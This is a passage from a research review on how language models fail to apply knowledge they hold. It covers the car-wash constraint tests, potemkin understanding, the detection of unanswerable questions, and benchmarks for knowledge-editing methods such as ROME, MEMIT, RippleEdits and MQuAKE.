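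Eleven open models averaged 31.9%, where guessing would give 10–12.5%. Giving them the full set raised the average to 33.9%, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 34.1%. Doing both raised it to 46.8%, compared with about 36% if the two gains had added up. A researcher who had supplied the set without asking for reasoning might have concluded that missing knowledge hardly mattered. Many of the models' errors seem to have had two causes, so correcting only one left the answer wrong.

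Models that knew more of the set didn't reliably answer better either. Mistral Small was among the best at listing the items but answered only 19.9% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3.5-27B listed them poorly and had the highest accuracy, 44.2%. Zhang and colleagues also hand-sorted 100 errors by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, attributing 42 to completeness, 38 to application, 17 to awareness and 3 to faults in the test. Gemini had reasoned step by step but hadn't been given the sets, so these counts don't show how many errors it would still have made with them.

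### Why a corrected answer doesn't prove a recall failure

Putting a fact in the prompt also signals that it matters. If the model then gets the task right, it may have been able to recall the fact all along but failed to identify it as relevant. The sentence about Oasis and the Boardwalk supplies the band's name and also draws attention to the part of the request that the model got wrong.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious problem. They had GPT-5.4 read the Korean models' reasoning on ordinary exam questions and classify each error. They then gave K-EXAONE and Solar Open the relevant knowledge for 702 questions. This corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had attributed to misremembered facts. It also corrected 75.9% and 78.9% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had attributed to misjudging when a correctly stated rule applies.

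Suppose a wrong answer is equally likely to be a recall error or an application error. At Solar Open's rates, a corrected answer raises the probability of a recall error from 50% to only 52%, and an answer that stays wrong lowers it to 42%. At K-EXAONE's rates, the probabilities are 55% and 27%. With both models, the test is more informative when the answer stays wrong. Some of the application errors may have been recall errors that GPT-5.4 misclassified, and some may have been corrected only because the model had another attempt.

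A researcher can make the prompt less of a hint by placing the fact among others of the same kind, such as the first venues of ten Manchester bands. Kim and colleagues partly did this in their main experiment, where GPT-5.4 wrote the facts without seeing the individual questions and the facts appeared under a neutral heading, "Reference material". It also helps to try the task with a reminder that leaves the fact out, like the one about checking the heat for meringues.

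The direct question can mislead in the other direction, because it often contains cues that the task lacks. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" names the band and specifies the kind of answer, and the model has nothing else to do. A model that answers it correctly may still be unable to recall the venue while planning a tour of Manchester, and the researcher would then mistake a recall failure for an application failure. A multiple-choice question gives even more help, because the options include the answer.

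Reasoning can create the same error. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models could recall 10–20% of the facts only after reasoning. If a researcher lets the model reason about the direct question but requires an immediate answer to the task, the model will appear to know those facts without applying them. The two tests should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning, and the direct question should start from the same information as the task.

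## Known facts that a model does not treat as relevant

A model can also fail on a question that depends on one obvious fact. In February 2026, someone asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get their car washed. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The question spread on social media, and *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across repeated attempts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the mistake "salience bias". The prompt states the distance but not that the car must make the trip too.

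### Walking or driving at every distance

Li and colleagues tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models. They made each model answer immediately, without reasoning, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

score = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. A score of +4.9 means the model gives "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a control errand, getting a coffee, where it makes sense to walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one.

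For coffee, a sensible model's score starts above zero and falls below it as the distance grows. For the car wash, a model that respected the constraint would score below zero at every distance, including 10 metres. Li and colleagues also expect this curve to be flat, because the distance no longer matters to the decision. If the distance decides the answer and the constraint is only one more influence on it, the car wash curve should instead look like the coffee curve moved down by a roughly fixed amount:

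car wash score at a given distance ≈ coffee score at that distance + shift (a negative number)

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift | First tested distance where it drives for coffee | First tested distance where it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
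| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The constraint lowered every model's score, so they all used it to some extent, but in six of the seven the effect was too small to change the answer at short distances. Qwen3-32B's average shift of −2.9 divides the odds of walking by about 18, but for a coffee 10 metres away those odds start at more than 4,000 to 1. The results were similar for filling a car's tank at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop.

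GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive to the car wash at every distance, but its car wash curve slopes like its coffee curve, and its shift is about the same size as those of models that failed. It gets the answer right mainly because it barely prefers walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. Li and colleagues conclude that it doesn't respect the constraint either. That conclusion is less certain than the one about the other six models, because a model that fully respected the constraint might still become surer about driving as the distance grew. The correlation between the two curves (0.80 to 0.97) is also weak evidence, because any two curves that fall steadily will correlate.

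A model's immediate answers may also differ from the advice it would give in conversation. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to get coffee even when the distance was 100 kilometres, which it probably would not recommend if it could reason first.

### Taking the constraint away

A model that always recommends driving gets the car wash question right without considering the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person could carry home. Each question offers a cautious action that the constraint requires, such as driving, and a more convenient one, such as walking. The researchers kept only pairs where at least four of five human raters chose the cautious action in one version and the convenient action in the other. They then measured:

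selectivity = P(cautious action when the constraint applies) − P(cautious action when it doesn't)

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, and a model that always drives has a selectivity of 0. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% and 31% of the time, for a selectivity of 0.61. The best of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88, about the same as the human raters' 0.87. The raters' score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

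All ten models applied nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones. The exception was questions like the car wash problem, where an object has to be at the destination. When the cautious action was correct, the models chose it 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these questions right, although Li and colleagues say that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. Some models may have learned the answer from the publicity, and newer models have come out since.

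Telling a model about a constraint can also make it apply the constraint where it doesn't belong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to versions of the questions from which they had removed the constraint. When the grading instructions mentioned the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without that mention, it made no mistakes.

### Prompts that bring out the constraint

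In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (February 2026), Jo tried to find out what a model needs to answer the car wash question correctly. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several sets of instructions, and the car wash was always 100 metres away.

Without instructions, the model never recommended driving to the car wash. When told that the user was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 answers. When it was instead told to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20, although these instructions contained no facts about the car. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task in terms of the person. Writing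 down the goal seems to have made the model treat the car as relevant.

When the model recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without instructions, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. None of these studies includes the direct question of whether a car has to be at the car wash, and Jo's follow-up comes closest. It reveals much of the answer, but the model could clearly use the fact once someone pointed to it. In about a tenth of the failures, the model had already written that the car needed to be there and recommended walking anyway.

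Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (March 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with one set of instructions. When Jo placed the same instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview coaching product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames other instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by changing only the order of the answer and the reasoning. The long prompt also had the model play a job candidate and limited the length of its replies, which could have had the same effect.

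Every errand in Jo's two studies needed the car, so the instructions may have made the model favour driving in general. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three similar instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04, while the same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.06. A separate instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious action 31 percentage points more often when nothing required it.

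*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on a wider range of such problems, with 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to walk or sail to a dock where a boat needs repairs, and another is whether to search online for help or phone the provider when the internet is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (extra reasoning before the answer) scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

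Questions like the car wash were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got all of them wrong, and the other six models averaged about 53%. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score on these questions by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. These differences come from very few answers, because the category has only five questions. Tang says that each model answered every question ten times, but the published totals imply three times, which would make the differences two answers for GPT-5.4 and one for Claude Opus 4.6. Tang also describes the questions as trivially easy for people but didn't test any people.

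### Defining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use concepts they could define. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. In three separate tasks, they then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, write a new example, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting.

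GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, recognised that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after the façades that supposedly hid the poverty of Russian villages. They measure them like this:

potemkin rate = share of wrong answers on concepts the model defined correctly × scaling factor

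The factor is 2 for judging examples, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. It is 1 for writing and editing examples. The average rates were 0.55 for judging and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Although its rate was higher, judging had a smaller share of wrong answers, about 27% compared with 40% for the other two tasks.

The researchers also explain why a few questions are usually enough to test a person. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function, f, that labels every possible definition or example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. They call a set of questions, S, a keystone if it is the smallest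 set for which this holds:

if f is an interpretation a person could have, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person can answer every keystone question about a concept correctly only by understanding the concept. A model might misinterpret the concept in a way no person would and still answer every question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubt that exams designed for people show what models understand. A model's exam score would still predict how it does on similar exam questions, but not necessarily on other tasks.

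This argument depends on definitions being good keystones, and many students can recite a definition they can't use. The researchers acknowledge that one might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula before believing that they understand it. They ran a stricter version that also required a model to judge several examples correctly, and found only modest improvements on further questions. However, they judged whether the model understood a concept by its answers to ten more questions. If all ten had to be right, a model with a 90% chance on each would pass about 35% of the time.

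The tasks may also just be difficult. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may not always spot it in a Reddit post, and someone who understands a rhyme scheme may still write a bad poem. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this objection with examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people. People who had defined the concepts correctly would have the same potemkin rate for judging examples if they misjudged about 27% of them, as the models did.

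Another of their tests compared a model's responses only with each other. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate conversation the researchers asked it whether what it had written was an example. The score was double the share of mismatches, as it was for judging examples, so GPT-4o's 0.64 means that its two responses conflicted 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, but it was still often wrong when editing, where its potemkin rate of 0.52 was one of the two worst.

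### Noticing that a question makes no sense

In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (March 2026), Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues tested whether models notice that a question can't be answered. They collected science questions with natural mistakes from about 100 students, and tested four older models on 1,000 that two annotators had independently judged unanswerable. They gave the models each question with one of three prompts: a plain request for an answer, the same request with an invitation to say if something prevented an answer, and a direct question about whether the question had a problem. The table shows how often the models identified the problem.

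| Prompt | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 34.9% | 10.8% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| With the invitation | 48.6% | 40.1% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Asked directly | 88.1% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 75.2% |

In one question, a set of card decks contains 543 clubs, and Jake holds 561 of them before putting 111 back. GPT-4 calculated that there were 93 clubs in the deck, but when asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake couldn't hold more clubs than there were. Ahn and colleagues examined 646 cases in which GPT-4 had recognised a problem only when asked directly. In about 35%, it had done the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, and in about 25%, it had answered only the part of the question that made sense. In another 12%, it seemed to favour a helpful-sounding answer over saying that there wasn't one.

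This test has the same weakness as asking about the car wash without a control errand. All 1,000 questions were flawed, so a model that called every question flawed would score 100% when asked directly. Ahn and colleagues don't report how often the models found problems in sound questions when asked directly, so the last row may overstate what they recognised.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own responses to the plain and direct prompts, teaching it to decide first whether to answer a question or assess it. It then identified the problem after a plain request 67.8% of the time, up from 10.8%, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed at about 34%. The training responses all came from the model itself, so this is good evidence that it already had much of the knowledge it needed. But such training can also lead a model to assess sound questions instead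 of answering them. A model trained in the same way on GPT-4's responses did so in about 13% of cases on a test of causal judgement, though never on GPQA.

### Belief, attention or skill

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may not believe that the car has to be there, may believe it but not treat it as relevant, or may be unable to turn it into the right advice.

Lack of belief is the least likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistake, because the model usually corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed. It also doesn't fit the scores of the seven open models, which all moved towards driving when the errand involved washing a car. On Schwitzgebel's account, though, a model that makes the same mistake with boats, tyres and rental cars has fewer of the dispositions that make up the belief than one that fails only when the distance is 50 metres.

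The best evidence for attention comes from a test in which Li and colleagues gave 14 models the same errands with a strong, medium or weak cue towards the wrong answer, such as a destination 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. The models answered 70.0%, 76.1% and 84.3% correctly, respectively. They needed the same fact each time, so the difference came from the strength of the cue. The invitation in Ahn and colleagues' test also helped without supplying any facts.

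Skill matters more in the experiments on concepts, since writing a poem that rhymes takes more than knowing what a rhyme is. A lack of skill may also explain the replies in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the car had to be at the car wash and then recommended walking. In those replies the model stated the fact but didn't draw the right conclusion from it.

As with recall and application failures, a direct question about the car would test whether the model believes the fact, and adding the fact to the prompt would test whether the model can use it. To test for attention, a researcher could remind the model to think about the goal, both for the car wash and for an errand that doesn't need the car. If the model wasn't paying attention, the reminder would correct its answer about the car wash without making it recommend driving for the other errand. People should take the same test, because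 a task that they also fail may just be hard.

Researchers could also look inside the network, which Li and colleagues suggest as a next step for their paired questions. If they found no sign of the constraint while the model was choosing its answer, the model probably hadn't retrieved it. If they found the constraint, and strengthening it changed the answer from "walk" to "drive", the model had retrieved the constraint but given it too little weight.

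## Edited facts and their ripple effects

Li and colleagues tested whether a model used the constraint in the car wash question by removing the constraint. Researchers can similarly test whether a model uses a stored fact by changing the fact. If a model states that meringues bake at 100°C and writes an oven program that heats to 100°C, the program may still come from a memorised recipe. To find out, a researcher changes the stored temperature to 250°C and checks that the model now states 250°C. If the program it now writes also heats to 250°C, the program depends on the stored fact.

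A deliberate change like this is a knowledge edit. It makes a clean test because the researcher knows which fact changed and can work out beforehand which other answers should change. Shortcuts also help the model less, since hardly any training text pairs meringues with 250°C. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects, although some papers, such as *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024), use the term for unwanted side effects.

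If the program still heats to 100°C, it may never have depended on the stated fact, or the edit may have changed only the model's answer to the direct question. How much the test shows about the model therefore depends on how the edit works.

### Ways to change a fact

Papers on editing represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Chrome, was developed by, Google). An edit replaces the object, for example changing Google to Apple. The best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing; Meng et al., 2022), changes the weights of the MLP in one layer.

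The last step of an MLP multiplies one list of numbers, the key, by a grid of weights, W, to produce another list, the value. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain the idea behind ROME and its successors: the key identifies the entity, and the value contains what the model has stored about it. To make Apple the developer of Chrome, ROME goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the name "Chrome" after several different openings, record the key at the last token of the name each time, and average these keys to get k.
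2. Search for a value, v*, that makes the model complete "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple".
3. Change W just enough that k produces v*.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the formula for the last step, which in slightly simplified notation is:

new W = W + (v* − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Here u is a version of k that gives less weight to patterns common in ordinary text, and uᵀk measures how much u and k overlap. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v*. The output for any other key q changes by the same vector as the output for k, multiplied by uᵀq / uᵀk, so a key that has no overlap with u keeps its old output.

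The edit affects any name whose key resembles the one for Chrome. It also affects other questions about Chrome, because at the name's last token the model hasn't yet processed the rest of the question.

MEMIT, a later method by the same group, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts MEMIT to changes that leave the outputs for a sample of unrelated keys unchanged. Another approach trains the model on many documents written as if the new fact were true.

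The simplest approach is to put the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, for example "Imagine that Apple would have been the developer of Chrome". If there are many edits, a program can store them in a list and add only the relevant ones to the prompt.

### Six tests of one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks an edit against six criteria. They illustrate the criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, who was not really related to him.

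| Criterion | Example question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | They now include Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | They now include Nicholas, because Prince founded the label |
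| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson? | They now include Nicholas, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first four criteria test whether the change spreads far enough, and the last two test whether it spreads too far. Both kinds of compositionality use two-hop questions. In the first kind, the edited fact is the first hop, and the model then has to recall Nicholas's profession. In the second kind, the edited fact is the second hop, so the model has to identify Prince as the label's founder before it can recall his siblings.

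ROME's formula suggests that some of these tests will be harder than others. An edit made through the key for "Prince" should carry over to "Prince Rogers Nelson" if the two names produce similar keys. But the question about Nicholas's sibling doesn't mention Prince, so the edit will barely affect the answer, which is another example of the reversal curse. The question about Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince either, so the network has to infer who he is, and the resulting internal state may not match the key that ROME recorded from his written name.

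RippleEdits contains 2,000 real facts that had recently appeared in Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 false edits to facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored an editing method only on edits after which the model stated the new fact. They also used only test questions whose supporting facts the model had known before the edit, so that missing knowledge would not count as a failure to spread the change.

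### Results from 2023

Weight edits did poorly, with average accuracy over the six criteria ranging from 38% to 66%, depending on the model. Subject aliasing was the exception, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. On GPT-2, ROME and MEMIT scored 27% and 29% on logical generalisation, and between 35% and 39% on the two kinds of compositionality. MEND, which uses a separately trained network to produce the weight change, scored 39% on logical generalisation but only 17% and 14% on compositionality.

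The three methods also scored only 34% to 39% on relation specificity. The model had answered all of the test questions correctly before the edit, so changing one fact about a subject made it get most of the other tested facts about that subject wrong. This may be because, in ROME's formula, everything the model has stored about Prince in that layer shares his key.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best overall. It beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion parameters) and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX (20 billion). With GPT-3, it averaged 78% to 90% across the three sets of edits. But on real recent facts, GPT-NeoX answered 29% of the first kind of compositionality question correctly with the fact in the prompt, compared with 54% after ROME.

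Later papers disagree about which criterion is hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) names logical generalisation, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) names the two kinds of compositionality. The answer depends on the editing method, as MEND's results show, and on the subject of the edited fact. After a ROME edit, GPT-J passed 53.8% of the logical generalisation tests for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a popular subject has more facts connected to it, so more has to change.

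When a test failed, the model usually didn't keep its old answer. The researchers labelled 200 failures for each combination of method and model, and the old answer survived in 10% to 32% of them. In the rest, the model either gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer, with replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery". Declining was especially common when the new fact was in the prompt, making up 71% of LLaMA's failures.

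### Chains of edited facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark, uses longer chains of two to four facts. It changes one or more facts in a chain and then tests the model with a question that depends on every fact in the chain. One question is which city houses the headquarters of the company that employs WALL-E's creator. Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, he works for Pixar, and Pixar is based in Emeryville, California.

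The researchers then make two edits. James Watt, the Scottish engineer, becomes the creator of WALL-E, and the University of Glasgow moves its headquarters to Beijing. The correct answer is now Beijing, and to reach it the model has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that the university employed Watt. The benchmark has 9,218 such cases, and the researchers ran their experiments on 3,000 of them. A second set of 1,868 cases uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister.

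The main results are for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The cases include only facts that this model could state before the edits.

| GPT-J | Edited facts it states | Cases where it states every fact in the chain | Full questions answered correctly | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
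| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before editing, GPT-J failed to combine the facts in about 60% of the chains it knew. After a ROME edit, this compositionality gap was at least 91%. Since GPT-J could state nearly all the facts in both cases, the wider gap comes from the form in which ROME stores a fact. Written reasoning helped less than one might expect, but GPT-J was a weak reasoner, and written reasoning hadn't helped it before the edits either.

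### How the layer affects the edit

To find out why ROME edits don't combine, He and colleagues made the same edits to GPT-J at different depths. They tested the model on 599 two-hop questions, which it answered without reasoning. The edited fact was the first hop in 240 questions and the second in 359. They also used another benchmark, CounterFact, to measure whether each edit left similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome should not move other Paris museums.

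| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | New first-hop fact stated when the question is reworded | Similar subjects left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 89.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 31.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 97.5% | 17.0% |

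He et al. identify three ways the edits fail, one of which comes from the order of the layers. An edit works best in an early layer if a question uses the fact in its first hop and in a late layer if it uses the fact in its second, because the network looks up the second fact in later layers. An editor can't know in advance whether future questions will use a fact in the first hop or the second, so any single layer is wrong for some of them.

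Edits in later layers also depend more on the wording. The average similarity between a subject's key in the original sentence and its key in a reworded sentence fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. ROME's formula ties the new fact to one key, so the edit weakens as the keys become less similar. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an edited model that answers correctly about "the president of the U.S." but not about "the U.S. leader".

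The third failure is that the new fact becomes too strong. Suppose a model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest building in the world, and someone asks which country the tallest building is in. The edited model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". To measure this, He and colleagues removed the first-hop answer (here, "Eiffel Tower") from the model's options and counted how many more questions it got right. For the unedited model, correct answers rose only from 121 to 125. After an edit at layer 5, they rose from 85 to 121, so the edited fact had been blocking 30% of the correct answers the model could otherwise have given. The original object was still among the model's ten most likely answers in 46% of cases, so a ROME edit seems to suppress the old fact without erasing it.

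The researchers then wrote the same fact into several layers at once so that either hop could use a copy. Editing six layers raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the model's text became repetitive, and only 17% of similar subjects kept their original facts.

The whole gain came from second-hop edits. First-hop edits did slightly worse with six layers than with layer 5 alone. When the edited fact is the second hop, its new object is also the final answer, so a model that repeats the new object too readily gets these questions right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the third failure rather than better reasoning.

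### Newer editing methods

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the ripple effects of five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, the methods changed 63% of the related facts that should have changed, but they also changed 65% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit changed 71% of these, although it is designed to preserve existing knowledge. It protects the keys of unrelated facts, but other facts about the same subject share the edited key.

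Their own method, joint neighbourhood optimisation, plans the edit together with its neighbours, meaning related facts that should change and those that shouldn't. It chooses the new values for all the changing facts at once and keeps them close together where the keys are similar. It also limits the size of a change when the key resembles that of a fact to be preserved. Finally, it checks whether the planned values would produce the right answers and rejects the edit if too many would fail. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 839 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects, made in successive batches.

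| Method | Edited fact stated | Logical generalisation | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 36.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Joint optimisation, making every edit | 98.9% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 66.5% |
| Joint optimisation, rejecting 3.7% of edits | 96.2% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Huang and colleagues used logical rules to generate the neighbouring facts and gave them to every method as further edits, so these scores don't measure whether consequences follow from a single edit. A model that passes a logical generalisation test may be repeating a consequence that the researchers wrote into its weights. Adding consequences as edits could be a good way to update a model, but it doesn't test whether the model can work them out itself. Even with these extra edits, AlphaEdit failed about 40% of the logical generalisation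 tests.

Methods that put the edits in the prompt have improved much more. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to read a list of edits, pick out the relevant ones and reason to an answer. On the 3,000 MQuAKE cases, it answered 97.0% of two-hop, 88.9% of three-hop and 95.6% of four-hop questions correctly. After ROME edits, the same base model scored 12.0%, 8.8% and 5.5%.

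The two approaches test different things, because a model that has the edits in its prompt doesn't need to recall them, and their presence suggests that they matter. To test whether this made the task easy, Wu and colleagues added up to four irrelevant edits to the list. Their model's accuracy on four-hop questions fell to 81.1%. The accuracy of EditCoT, an earlier method that also uses written reasoning, fell from 67.5% to 30.1%.

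Stored facts can also override facts in the prompt. A later paper, *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), describes a model that reasoned from "NASA" to "Houston" even though an edit in the prompt ruled this out.

### Faults in MQuAKE

A model can score high on MQuAKE without combining the facts. Wu and colleagues found that the object of an edited fact is the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases. For example, one of the two edits for the WALL-E question moves the university to Beijing, and the answer is Beijing. A model that picks a city from the list of edits gets the question right without knowing who created WALL-E.

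Wu and colleagues tested the methods separately on these cases. RAE, which looks up edits in an external knowledge base, got 95.0% of them right and averaged 78.8% on all 3,000 cases, which implies about 53% on the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that exposed answers raised the score considerably. The model that Wu and colleagues trained scored 97% on the exposed cases and, by the same calculation, 89% on the rest.

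Wu and colleagues' own high scores may have another weakness. They trained the model on MQuAKE's main set of 9,218 cases and say it doesn't overlap with the 3,000 test cases. But Zhong and colleagues say they drew the 3,000 from the 9,218. Unless Wu and colleagues removed those cases first, they trained the model on the test questions.

The usual scoring rule is also generous, because a model passes a case if it correctly answers any one of three wordings of the same question. A model with an independent 40% chance of answering each wording correctly would pass 78% of cases. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore reports the share of individual questions answered correctly as well as the share of cases passed.

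A model can also reach the right answer by the wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy, a stricter measure that counts an answer only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports both final-answer and hop-wise accuracy for MeLLo, an in-prompt method from the original MQuAKE paper. With GPT-4o mini, MeLLo got 33.2% of final answers right but only 8.2% of complete chains. Training can widen this gap. *Reason-KE++* found that rewarding a model only for its final answers raised its final accuracy but lowered its hop-wise accuracy to 19%.

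However, a chain that differs from the expected one isn't always wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking where the First Lady of the United States was born, after an edit that changes the president. A model can first identify the president and then the president's wife, which leads it to the edit. It can also identify the First Lady directly from memory without looking up the president, which the researchers call edit skipping. The second route would be reasonable if nothing had changed, but after the edit the two routes lead to different people.

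When researchers inject hundreds of cases at once, the edits may conflict because one case changes a fact that another needs. Zhong and colleagues corrected this problem in their 3,000 cases in September 2024, so scores from before and after the correction may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues used another set, MQuAKE-2002, which leaves out the cases whose answers such conflicts would break. On this set, MEMIT's score on Llama 3 8B still fell from 13.2% when cases were edited one at a time to 4.3% when all were edited together, so conflicts don't explain all the damage from making many edits.

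### What should follow from a false fact

All these tests assume that someone knows what should follow from an edit, which is often unclear when the edit introduces a false fact. Cohen and colleagues describe an edit that makes London the capital of France, which could mean either that the French government has moved to Britain or that London is now a French city. They also say that moving Rome from Italy to France should change the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. The Colosseum would clearly be in France, but the Romans might well go on speaking Italian.

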